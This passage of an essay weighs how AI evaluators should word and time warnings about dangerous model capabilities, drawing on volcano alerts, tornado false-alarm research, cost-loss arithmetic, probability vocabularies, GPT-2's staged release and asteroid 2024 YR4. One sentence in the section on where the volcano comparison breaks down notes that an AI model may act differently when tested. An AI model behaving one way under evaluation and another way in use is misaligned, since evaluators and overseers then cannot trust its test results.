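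USGS then changed its scale. In January 1983 a stronger swarm of earthquakes nearly led its scientists to declare a watch. That October the agency published new rules that abolished the two lower levels and kept only a formal hazard warning, which it would issue when it expected the public to respond. By 1984 the notice for Long Valley was gone. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth* reported that headquarters had made the change without consulting the scientists who studied the area, after local politicians and businesses had lobbied for it. The agency's director, Dallas Peck, acknowledged receiving many critical letters but denied they had swayed him. He said a scale borrowed from weather forecasting suited hurricanes, which people can see coming, better than eruptions.

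The town had rejected the lowest level of warning in 1982, but when unrest returned in 1989, a frustrated local official asked for guidance on what to do short of a full warning. Hill and his colleagues produced a five-letter code, from E up to A. Scientists and officials used it successfully, but journalists and the public widely misunderstood it. In June 1997 Hill and his colleagues replaced the letters with four colours, which Hill reports worked well during a strong episode of unrest that began the following month.

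The colour code also had a rule for lowering the alert level, which AI developers' warnings generally lack. Once activity had fallen below the threshold for the current level, Red changed to Orange after one day, Orange to Yellow after seven, and Yellow to Green after 14. Residents could therefore know in advance how long a warning would last once activity had fallen, and the agency had less room to end it early because of complaints.

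### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Three years after the notice at Long Valley, officials in Colombia faced a similar choice, and the outcome was far worse. Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano, had been restless for about a year when it erupted on the night of 13 November 1985. The eruption was fairly small, but it melted part of the ice and sent mudflows down the surrounding valleys. The mudflows took more than two hours to reach the town of Armero, then buried it, and about 23,000 people died.

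Scientists had produced a map in October showing Armero in the path of such flows. There was still time to move people to higher ground after the eruption began, but no effective evacuation order reached most of the town. The volcanologist Barry Voight, who reconstructed the disaster in 1990, blamed a series of human errors and found that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

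Armero shows the main weakness of leaving scientists to describe the danger and officials to respond. This works only if officials have decided beforehand what they will do at each stage and can quickly reach the people at risk. A better scale might have made the message clearer, but officials would still have lacked a plan and a working chain of communication.

### Pinatubo, 1991

The scientists who responded to Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had this disaster in mind. In *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues recall that they feared losing credibility by warning too early, but knew that even a small eruption could kill thousands. Pinatubo's old deposits showed that its past eruptions had been very large.

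When steam explosions began at Mount Pinatubo in April 1991, nobody had instruments on the volcano. Members of the Aeta, an indigenous people living on its slopes, reported the activity to the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) through a missionary nun. PHIVOLCS set up a portable seismograph, recorded about 500 earthquakes, and recommended evacuating everyone within 10 km of the summit. A small USGS team arrived later that month with more equipment. On 13 May the scientists measured sulphur dioxide emissions of about 500 tonnes a day, which suggested that molten rock was involved. Emissions rose tenfold over the next two weeks.

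The scientists had no record of how Pinatubo behaved before an eruption, so they decided they couldn't promise a specific prediction. They introduced a five-level scale for the amount of unrest, and PHIVOLCS paired it with a "danger zone" that it advised people to leave. Local officials and disaster councils then ordered the evacuations. The dates below come from *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, and from a later presentation by Newhall, one of the USGS scientists.

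| Date in 1991 | Level | Meaning | Radius of danger zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 2 | Unrest probably involves molten rock | 10 km |
| 5 June | 3 | Eruption possible within two weeks | 10 km |
| 7 June | 4 | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 20 km |
| 9 June | 5 | Eruption in progress | 20 km |
| 14 June | 5 | Eruption in progress | 30 km |
| 15 June | 5 | Eruption in progress | 40 km |

The first large explosions came on 12 June and the main eruption on 15 June. More than 60,000 people had fled by then, and the scientists estimated that over 20,000 of them would certainly have died if they had stayed. The eruption itself killed between 200 and 300 people. The Congressional Research Service's *Alaska’s Active Volcanoes* (2025) gives a toll of 850, which is still small for one of the largest eruptions of the century.

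The warnings succeeded despite several faults. Newhall later called the move to Level 5 on 9 June premature but helpful. By the Level 3 wording, "eruption possible within 2 weeks", the scientists meant that an eruption might occur in that time. Many people first thought it would come exactly two weeks later and then, after an explanation, that it would definitely come within the two weeks. The scientists concluded that a Filipino phrase meaning "might occur" would have been clearer than the English "possible".

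Tayag and colleagues surveyed 234 households after the eruption and found that 71% had known of the danger before 9 June. Some 58% left when and as officials advised, while 23% delayed and 6% sent only some members of the family away. People who stayed gave reasons such as the harvest, a lack of transport, or a belief that the eruption wouldn't reach them. The survey covered only survivors, so it probably slightly overstates how well people responded. In communities that belonged to an Aeta organisation, where the scientists had shown a film of what eruptions do, everyone received the warning and responded appropriately.

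The same scale caused an overreaction in July 1992, when lava reached the surface quietly and began to form a dome. Level 5 was defined as an eruption in progress, however dangerous, so PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 5 but kept the danger zone at 10 km. Some local officials assumed that Level 5 meant a repeat of 1991, and one town council ordered people outside the zone to evacuate. PHIVOLCS rewrote the scale that December, reserving Level 5 for large explosive eruptions and replacing the precise periods with looser ones, such as "within hours to days".

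Looking back, Punongbayan and colleagues thought they should have worried less about overstating the hazard and more about speeding up preparations, because the volcano "almost overtook" them. That is good advice for a volcano like Pinatubo, but it comes from people whose warning proved right. The scientists at Long Valley issued a much milder warning and spent years repairing their relationship with the town. Neither group could have known beforehand whether its volcano would erupt. How people respond after repeated false alarms is a separate question with its own research.

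### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An observatory sets levels by comparing a volcano with its own past. AI evaluators have a much shorter record, and developers release a new model every few months. Repeating the same tests gives evaluators a baseline for performance but not for harm. Experts at Pinatubo managed without a baseline, but they understood how rising molten rock produces earthquakes and gas. No comparably reliable theory connects a model's test score to an attack.

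Volcanologists also have many past eruptions to learn from. Mount St Helens in Washington State erupted repeatedly in a similar way between 1980 and 1986, and scientists learned to forecast its explosions. They accurately warned of 19 out of 21, some as much as three weeks ahead. Where a volcano has no recorded history, its deposits show how far earlier eruptions reached, and the team at Pinatubo used these to draw its hazard map. AI evaluators have a few incidents to study, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but no series of catastrophes from which to estimate how often a worrying test result comes before serious harm.

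USGS runs its own instruments, and those at Long Valley send readings to its offices continuously. Volcanologists still have some problems with access. Snow and bad weather at times limited monitoring of Mount Spurr in Alaska after USGS raised the volcano's alert level in October 2024, and the team at Pinatubo had to measure gas from a borrowed Air Force helicopter. Outside AI evaluators have a different problem, because they depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and developers have a commercial interest in what the evaluators find.

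An AI model may act differently during a test, whereas a volcano behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching it. People's responses to AI warnings also change the danger itself. A developer can delay a release or add safeguards, but nobody can delay an eruption. An attacker who reads that a model is good at a certain kind of intrusion may decide to use it for that.

Lowering the level would be harder as well. USGS can return a volcano to Normal when the eruption stops and instruments show only background activity. An AI model doesn't lose its abilities on its own, and the developer can't take it back once people have downloaded it. The risk may still fall if hospitals repair their software or laboratories check their customers more carefully, so an evaluator would have to monitor those defences as well as the model to justify lowering the level.

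## How many false alarms can a warning system afford?

Scientists gave early warnings at both Long Valley and Pinatubo, but only Pinatubo erupted. Anyone who warns before the evidence is conclusive will sometimes raise a false alarm, and a system that never raised one would probably miss many real dangers. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how burdensome a response is, how much people could lose without it, and whether they keep responding after false alarms. Evaluators can weigh the first two with simple arithmetic. Psychologists and social scientists have studied the third for about 40 years, with conflicting results.

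### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protection costs C and prevents a loss L, which would otherwise occur with probability p. Going without protection costs p × L on average, so protection is cheaper on average when p is greater than C/L. If protection costs 25 and the loss is 100, it is worth paying for once the probability passes 25%. If protection prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 50%.

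Under this rule, people should act on a warning as long as its chance of being false is below 1 − C/L. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, a warning can be worth acting on even when it has almost a 90% chance of being false. This limit applies to the weakest warning an evaluator issues. The evaluator's false-alarm ratio, the share of all its warnings that prove false, should normally be lower because its other warnings rest on better evidence.

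About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). A family can still reasonably shelter every time, because protection from a tornado is worth a few minutes in a bathroom or basement. But those minutes add up across a country. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, when forecasters warned whole counties at a time. It values those hours at $2.7 billion a year.

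### What a positive test result means

To apply the rule, an AI evaluator needs the probability that a model really has a dangerous capability. That depends on the accuracy of the test and also on the base rate, the share of tested models that have the capability. Suppose the base rate is 5%, and the test catches 90% of the models with the capability but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

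| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Lacks the capability | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged models have the capability, so a flagged model has a 32% chance of having it. For a model that isn't flagged, the chance is 5 in 860, or about 0.6%. The 32% figure is far below the 90% that many people would expect from a "90% accurate" test. Harmless models are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many false flags.

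If protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, the evaluator should still warn about every flagged model, even though about two in three warnings will be false. Suppose protection costs 1 unit per model, the loss is 10 units, and, for simplicity, every unprotected model with the capability leads to the loss. Acting on every flag would cost 140 units for protection, and the five missed models would add 50 in losses, for a total of 190. Ignoring the test and protecting against no models would lead to losses of 500, and protecting against all 1,000 models would cost 1,000.

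The base rate is the least certain number in this example. If only 1% of models had the capability, a positive result would have about an 8% chance of being real, below the 10% threshold. At a base rate of 20%, the chance would be 69%. The decision to warn changes at a base rate of about 1.2%, but for most dangerous capabilities, evaluators have too few confirmed cases to distinguish 1% from 2%. Past models may also be a poor guide to the next one, since newer models are generally more capable.

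False alarms also become more likely as an evaluator runs more tests. If it runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model and each has a 5% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An evaluator that tested 20 harmless models a year would flag about 13 of them. Requiring a second independent test to confirm each flag would cut the chance of a false alarm on each harmless model to about 5%, but the evaluator would then catch fewer real dangers. If each test detects a capability 90% of the time, both will detect it only 81% of the time. Real tests are also rarely independent, because they often share prompts, tools and assumptions.

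The 90% detection rate is itself a simplification. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, present a mathematical model in which detection depends on how far an AI system has passed a threshold. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and let r(u) stand for the sensitivity of the available tests at level u. If a system's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests place it below the threshold is

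exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

If sensitivity is constant at 1 per unit of severity, the tests miss a system one unit past the threshold 37% of the time, and a system two units past it 14% of the time. They almost always miss a system that has only just crossed the threshold, so the evaluator tends to find out late. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never indicate an ability that a system lacks, so their model includes misses but not false alarms, although tests on stand-in tasks can produce both.

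### Where the rule strains

The cost-loss rule assumes that the same person bears both the cost and the loss. When an evaluator warns about an AI model, the developer may bear the cost of delaying the release, while strangers would suffer most of the harm. In the example above, a developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the loss would compare a cost of 1 with a loss of 1, and would want to be certain before it acted. A member of the public who lost nothing from the delay would want it at any probability above zero. The two could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether the warning was excessive. The businesses in Mammoth Lakes were in a similar position to the developer, since the 1982 notice cost them trade whether or not the volcano erupted.

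If L is extreme, as in a pandemic, C/L may be so small that almost any suspicion justifies action, and an evaluator following the rule would warn about nearly every model. The rule is more useful when evaluators apply it separately to each possible response. Another week of testing might cost 1% of the loss it could prevent, and withholding a model for a year might cost 40%. A 32% chance that the capability is real would justify the extra week but not the year.

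The rule also treats each warning as if it were the only one. False alarms may make people less likely to respond to the next warning, which researchers call the cry wolf effect or warning fatigue. If so, each false alarm does further harm that C doesn't include.

### Laboratory evidence on warning fatigue

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the best-known early experiments on false alarms, described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. This suggests that a cancelled threat makes the next one less credible, but people who feel less afraid may still take precautions.

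Later experiments measured decisions. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked students to run an imaginary road maintenance company and decide on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. The misses and total costs below follow from LeClerc's figures.

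| Chance at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes missed | Cost of always following the advice | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 |

Participants trusted advice more when it raised fewer false alarms, even when the advice was worse. On average, they most trusted the aid that warned only when the chance of a freeze reached 40%, although it missed 11 of the 18 freezes and following it would have cost $15,000 more than following the best advice. An evaluator that judged its warnings by how much people trusted them could likewise become too reluctant to warn.

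Changes in trust did not match changes in behaviour either. Compared with a control group that received no advice, the two middle groups followed the advice most closely, while the 40% group was no more likely to do what the aid recommended. Cutting the false-alarm ratio from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, concluded that both very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, and that telling people the probability of freezing helped more than slightly reducing false alarms. The experiment covered only ratios from 53% to 68%, so it can't show what would happen if a system went from mostly false alarms to very few.

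Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a clearer effect using small amounts of real money. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. When protection cost 75 tokens, players did best to take the risk unless they had reason to think a loss was especially likely. Players who received only a recommendation to buy protection followed it 62% of the time. Players who instead saw the probability of a loss bought protection in 88% of the rounds that called for it. Earlier wrong forecasts reduced compliance in both groups, but more among players who received only recommendations.

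After wrong forecasts, players became less willing to follow advice to change what they would normally have done, but they kept following advice to carry on as usual. In a version where protection was cheap and the normal choice was to buy it, errors likewise made players less willing to follow advice to stop buying it. If this holds outside the laboratory, a string of false alarms would do the most damage to warnings that ask people to give up something they already use. Explaining how the experimenters had worked out the advice did little to help.

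### Hurricanes and tornadoes

Players in laboratory experiments see the result of every decision within seconds and risk a few dollars at most. Real warnings are rarer and the stakes are higher. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter sent interviewers to the coast less than two weeks after Fran. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports that of 271 people in two South Carolina resorts, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. About three in four had made the same choice both times. Among those who said they would stay for the next hurricane, most thought their homes were safe and few blamed the earlier false alarms.

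This is only partly reassuring. Fran was the stronger storm, and even more people might have left if they had not already made one unnecessary trip. We also can't infer much about the effect of ten evacuations from two. Dow found that residents did not consider official advice particularly reliable and preferred to study the storm's track on the Weather Channel. She interpreted this as a loss of credibility for officials. But the survey did not measure trust before Bertha, so it can't show whether the false alarms reduced it.

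The strongest evidence of harm comes from tornado deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. They used data from 1986 onward and controlled for factors such as each tornado's strength and how much notice people had. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local false-alarm ratio went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, but Simmons and Sutter could not tell whether the victims had ignored a warning. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous in ways their analysis didn't account for.

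Forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings, which made them more likely to miss storms. Simmons still saw merit in reducing false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) studied people's behavior directly. They telephoned 804 households soon after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010 and compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over about three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to take any protective action. The study's central estimate was that the odds of acting were about 18% lower when the ratio was 10 percentage points higher. The researchers urged caution, and the sample had clear flaws. Only 11% of the numbers called produced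 an interview, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with an average of 13% in the counties surveyed.

Residents were also largely unaware of the false alarm ratio that seemed to affect them. Almost two-thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. The official ratio did not predict their ratings once the researchers allowed for other factors, and their ratings did not predict whether they took shelter.

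*False Alarms and Missed Events*, a regional survey by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), found that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. People who trusted it less were also less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado. Ripberger and colleagues counted both false alarms and missed tornadoes as errors, so a forecaster who issued fewer warnings to protect the service's credibility could instead damage it by missing tornadoes. People's perceptions also partly reflected what had happened where they lived.

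The largest of these studies found little sign of fatigue. In 2016 Lim and colleagues ran four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the American Southeast. On average, participants thought 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the real average for their counties was about 87%. The real ratio did not predict whether they had acted on a past warning, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. When asked how they would react to a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, though 44% said they would be more critical of it. When no tornado appeared, participants reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning.

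### Why the results differ

The two survey teams that compared official false-alarm ratios with reported behaviour reached different answers. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, because the margin of error in Lim and colleagues' surveys excludes an effect as large as Trainor and colleagues' central estimate. But the teams asked about different things. Trainor and colleagues asked what people had done in one event a few weeks before, while Lim and colleagues relied on memories of an earlier warning that could be much older. Ripberger and colleagues asked about imaginary events. People can easily overestimate how sensibly they would behave, so I give the most weight to recent behaviour and casualties, which both point to some fatigue.

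The Southeast surveys also included very few people who lived where tornado warnings were usually right. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. The surveys can show that a false alarm ratio of 95% is not much worse than one of 80%, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if most warnings were correct.

People's tolerance for false alarms probably also depends on whether they know the reasons behind them. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a justified warning of an event that didn't happen, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued. Some of the second group thought forecasters had lied. The National Weather Service had no regular way of telling the public that a warning had proved false, or why, so people had to guess. LeClerc cites research on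 alarms for drivers in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could see what had triggered them. AI evaluators could apply this with little effort by publishing their reasons when they withdraw a warning.

The example of the 1,000 models shows how strong fatigue must be before an evaluator should warn less. If everyone responds to every warning, using the test saves 310 units compared with ignoring it. Suppose the evaluator adopts a stricter standard that catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. The false-alarm ratio falls from 68% to 45%, but the saving also falls, to about 287 units, because the evaluator misses 15 dangerous models instead of 5. The stricter standard is better only if it raises the response rate by more than 8%, for example from 80% of warnings to 87%.

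If Trainor and colleagues' estimate applied to AI, the new response rate would be about 86%, and the two standards would perform almost equally well. Lim and colleagues' results would favour the original standard. If the loss were 100 times the cost of protection instead of 10 times, the response rate would have to rise by about 27% to justify the stricter standard. Fatigue is therefore a good reason to avoid careless warnings and to check flags where time allows, but a weak reason to withhold a warning about a severe danger that is easy to guard against.

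Tornado research may not apply to AI warnings, which often call for a less definite action than going to the basement. Many AI warnings also go to a small number of developers, officials and security teams, who receive them repeatedly and can track which ones were right. In that respect, these recipients are more like the laboratory players, who showed fatigue, than like families who hear a siren a few times a year.

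### What counts as a false alarm in AI?

Lim and colleagues explain that the National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado occurs, if the service can't confirm one, or if the tornado strikes outside the warned place or time. This strict definition makes forecasters' records easy to compare. If AI evaluators treated every unconfirmed danger the same way, almost all of their warnings would count as false alarms, including some that had prevented harm.

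A warning about a dangerous capability is a claim about what a model can do, so it is a false alarm only if the model can't do it. It isn't a false alarm just because nobody has used the model to cause harm. Criminals may not have noticed the capability, they may have found an easier method, or safeguards may have stopped them. A warning that criminals will use the model within six months is a different claim, and it can be wrong even when the capability is real. Evaluators who don't say which claim they are making will find it hard to defend their record later.

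Precautions remove much of the evidence about whether a model would have caused harm, just as evacuating a town removes the evidence of how many people would have died there. But evaluators can still test a withheld model's capabilities again, with better methods or more participants, to find out whether the first result was a fluke. Retesting works better for confirming a warning than for disproving it, so some warnings will stay unresolved for years. Evaluators should count these separately from their successes and false alarms.

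### GPT-2

The best-known disputed case began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in fairly convincing prose. The company published only a small version at first because it was concerned that people could use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, a process it called staged release. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and news reports often described the model as too dangerous to release.

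OpenAI used the nine months to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell University found that people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two other researchers had already published their own copy of the full model in August, so OpenAI's restrictions could not have prevented misuse for much longer.

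Many people now remember the warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm, since far more capable models are in everyday use, and that is partly fair. The full model's free release in November 2019 allowed a rough test of the warning, and no flood of GPT-2 propaganda followed, so the warning of serious harm from that model looks like a false alarm. But the claim that language models could write text that readers would believe was correct, and later models made machine-written spam and propaganda a real problem. The Weather Service would not count a tornado warning as correct if the tornado came years later from a different storm, but a government deciding whether to prepare for fake text would have found the early notice useful.

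OpenAI's decision looks better under the cost-loss rule than it does in hindsight. The delay inconvenienced researchers, but it was short and OpenAI could reverse it, so even a modest chance of serious misuse could have justified it. Nobody had a reliable estimate of that chance in February 2019. The company would have been easier to judge if it had said at the start what it expected to see by November if the danger was real. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in 2026, some commentators again suspected hype, but this time a government institute published its own test results within days.

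## How should an uncertain finding be worded?

An evaluator should state separately how likely the danger is, how good the evidence is and how bad the outcome would be, because any one of these can change without the others. A 10% chance that a model can break into hospital networks might rest on several careful trials or on one expert's guess, and the estimate based on a guess is more likely to change when new results arrive. A brief website failure and an epidemic might be equally likely but would call for very different responses. The phrase "serious risk" is too vague because it could describe a likely but minor harm as well as an unlikely catastrophe.

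### What readers hear in "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, officially defines its probability words. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested whether readers understood the words that way in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They asked 223 people at an American university to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could click to open the IPCC's table of definitions. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each probability word.

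When people weren't given the ranges, about 53% of their best estimates fell outside the official range, nearly always because they were too close to 50%. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The typical reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the official maximum, although some of those sentences contained a second negative, which probably added to the confusion. Letting people click to see the table helped only a little. Printing the range beside the word cut misreadings to 41%, which is still high.

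*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, that found the same pattern. In every sample, people understood the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of readings matched the official meaning when people saw only words, and 40% did when they also saw numbers. An AI evaluator may therefore alarm some readers by calling a catastrophe "very unlikely" and fail to convince others by calling a capability "very likely".

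Words for probability also suggest things other than probability. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "it is unlikely" with "there is a small possibility" in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one of their eight experiments, 481 British residents took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 20%. But 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". When asked to name a rise in sea level that fitted the phrase, 60% of the "unlikely" group chose one that no climate model had produced, compared with 11% of the other group.

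"Unlikely" makes people think of reasons why something won't happen, so it is a poor choice when the evaluator wants them to prepare in case it does. The wording's effect on behaviour is less certain. In another experiment, people were about equally concerned whichever phrase they read, although they perceived more scientific agreement behind "a small probability" or a plain range of 10–33% than behind "unlikely".

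### Do numbers cost trust?

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The text gave a figure alone, with a range, or with a sentence warning that it could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers' average trust in the figure was 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two averages was small enough to be due to chance.

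The researchers pooled the four online experiments and expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website in October 2019, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the headline rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

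This doesn't prove that numbers are better than words in general, because the verbal statement was vaguer than the range and people may have been reacting to the vagueness. Official statistics are also more familiar than AI evaluations, and the 15-point result from the fictional trial of 80 novices has a wider margin of error, relative to its size, than any figure in these experiments. But the results suggest that evaluators would lose little trust by giving a range. They should write it out in full beside the central figure. In one experiment, trust in the number did not fall significantly when readers saw "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", but it did when they saw the same range without the central figure, or "116,000 (±99,000)". Adding the word "estimated" had no effect, because readers didn't seem to notice it.

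### A vocabulary from the intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies have had to explain uncertain threats to busy officials for decades. In a survey the CIA published, 240 analysts and 63 policy officers largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers also consistently took the words to mean lower probabilities than the analysts did. The scientists at Pinatubo had the same trouble with "possible" in 1991.

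The agencies' best-known failure, the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, also involved loose wording. According to the National Intelligence University, it used statements of confidence without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, now sets the vocabulary in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203.

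| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive treats confidence separately from likelihood. Confidence depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how well the analyst understands the subject. A report must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader who sees "high confidence" next to "unlikely" can easily confuse the two. Analysts should also say what new information would change their judgement, and whether that judgement differs from what they said before. AI evaluators could adopt all of these rules without much difficulty.

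Evaluators can't rely on words alone to convey probability, because official vocabularies disagree. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the scale American intelligence analysts use but "unlikely" on the IPCC's. The intelligence scale also goes no lower than 1%, so it has no term for a one-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic, which would be well worth guarding against. For very small probabilities of very large harms, an evaluator should give a number, preferably as a frequency such as "about 1 in 1,000", and say how rough it is.

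### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025, astronomers gave the public a small and changing probability that an asteroid would hit Earth. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024, and early calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of impact on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that a month later three orbit-calculation centres independently agreed that the chance had passed 1%. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, must issue a notice when an object more than about 10 metres across passes that threshold. On 29 January it sent its first real notification to the United Nations, giving the asteroid's likely size (40 to 90 metres) and the date and probability of impact.

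The asteroid also reached Level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with its likely severity. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of an impact that could cause local destruction. The level alone can therefore mislead readers about the chance of a collision. Apophis had a slightly lower peak chance in 2004, at 2.7%, but reached Level 4 because it is several times wider. The notices about 2024 YR4 avoided this problem by giving probability and size separately.

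The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. It was 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after, according to Sky at Night Magazine. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004% and ended the alert.

Astronomers expect this rise and sudden fall, though it can look like a mistake followed by a correction. Suppose that an asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line 1,000,000 km long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2% simply because the line is shorter. At 100,000 km, the chance would be about 13% if Earth were still on the line. For most asteroids, the line eventually shrinks to one side of Earth, and the chance falls to zero.

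A 3% estimate of an impact can be sound even if the asteroid misses. If astronomers' estimates are good, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3% will miss, after first looking more threatening than they turn out to be. The European Space Agency (ESA) told the public in January that such probabilities often rise before dropping to zero. Around the same time, a NASA orbit specialist privately forecast a 70% chance that the estimate would pass 1%. People who hear such a forecast beforehand are less likely to take the rise as proof of danger or the fall as proof of incompetence.

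ESA also advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact was a 99% chance of no impact. NASA declined to publish a map of places the asteroid might hit, because most of its possible paths missed Earth. An amateur published a fairly accurate one, and a newspaper redrew it to include several more countries. Borzych judged that most coverage was still factual. Journalists often asked why the impact probability kept changing.

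AI evaluators can tell people in advance how further testing might change an estimate. They can't be as precise as astronomers, who have an excellent theory of how asteroids move and could check one another's calculations. At the peak, the three centres' estimates were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%, which is close agreement for such a small chance. If two teams of AI evaluators estimated the probability that a model would help cause a biological attack, their answers could easily differ by a factor of 100.

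### Japan's Nankai Trough advisory

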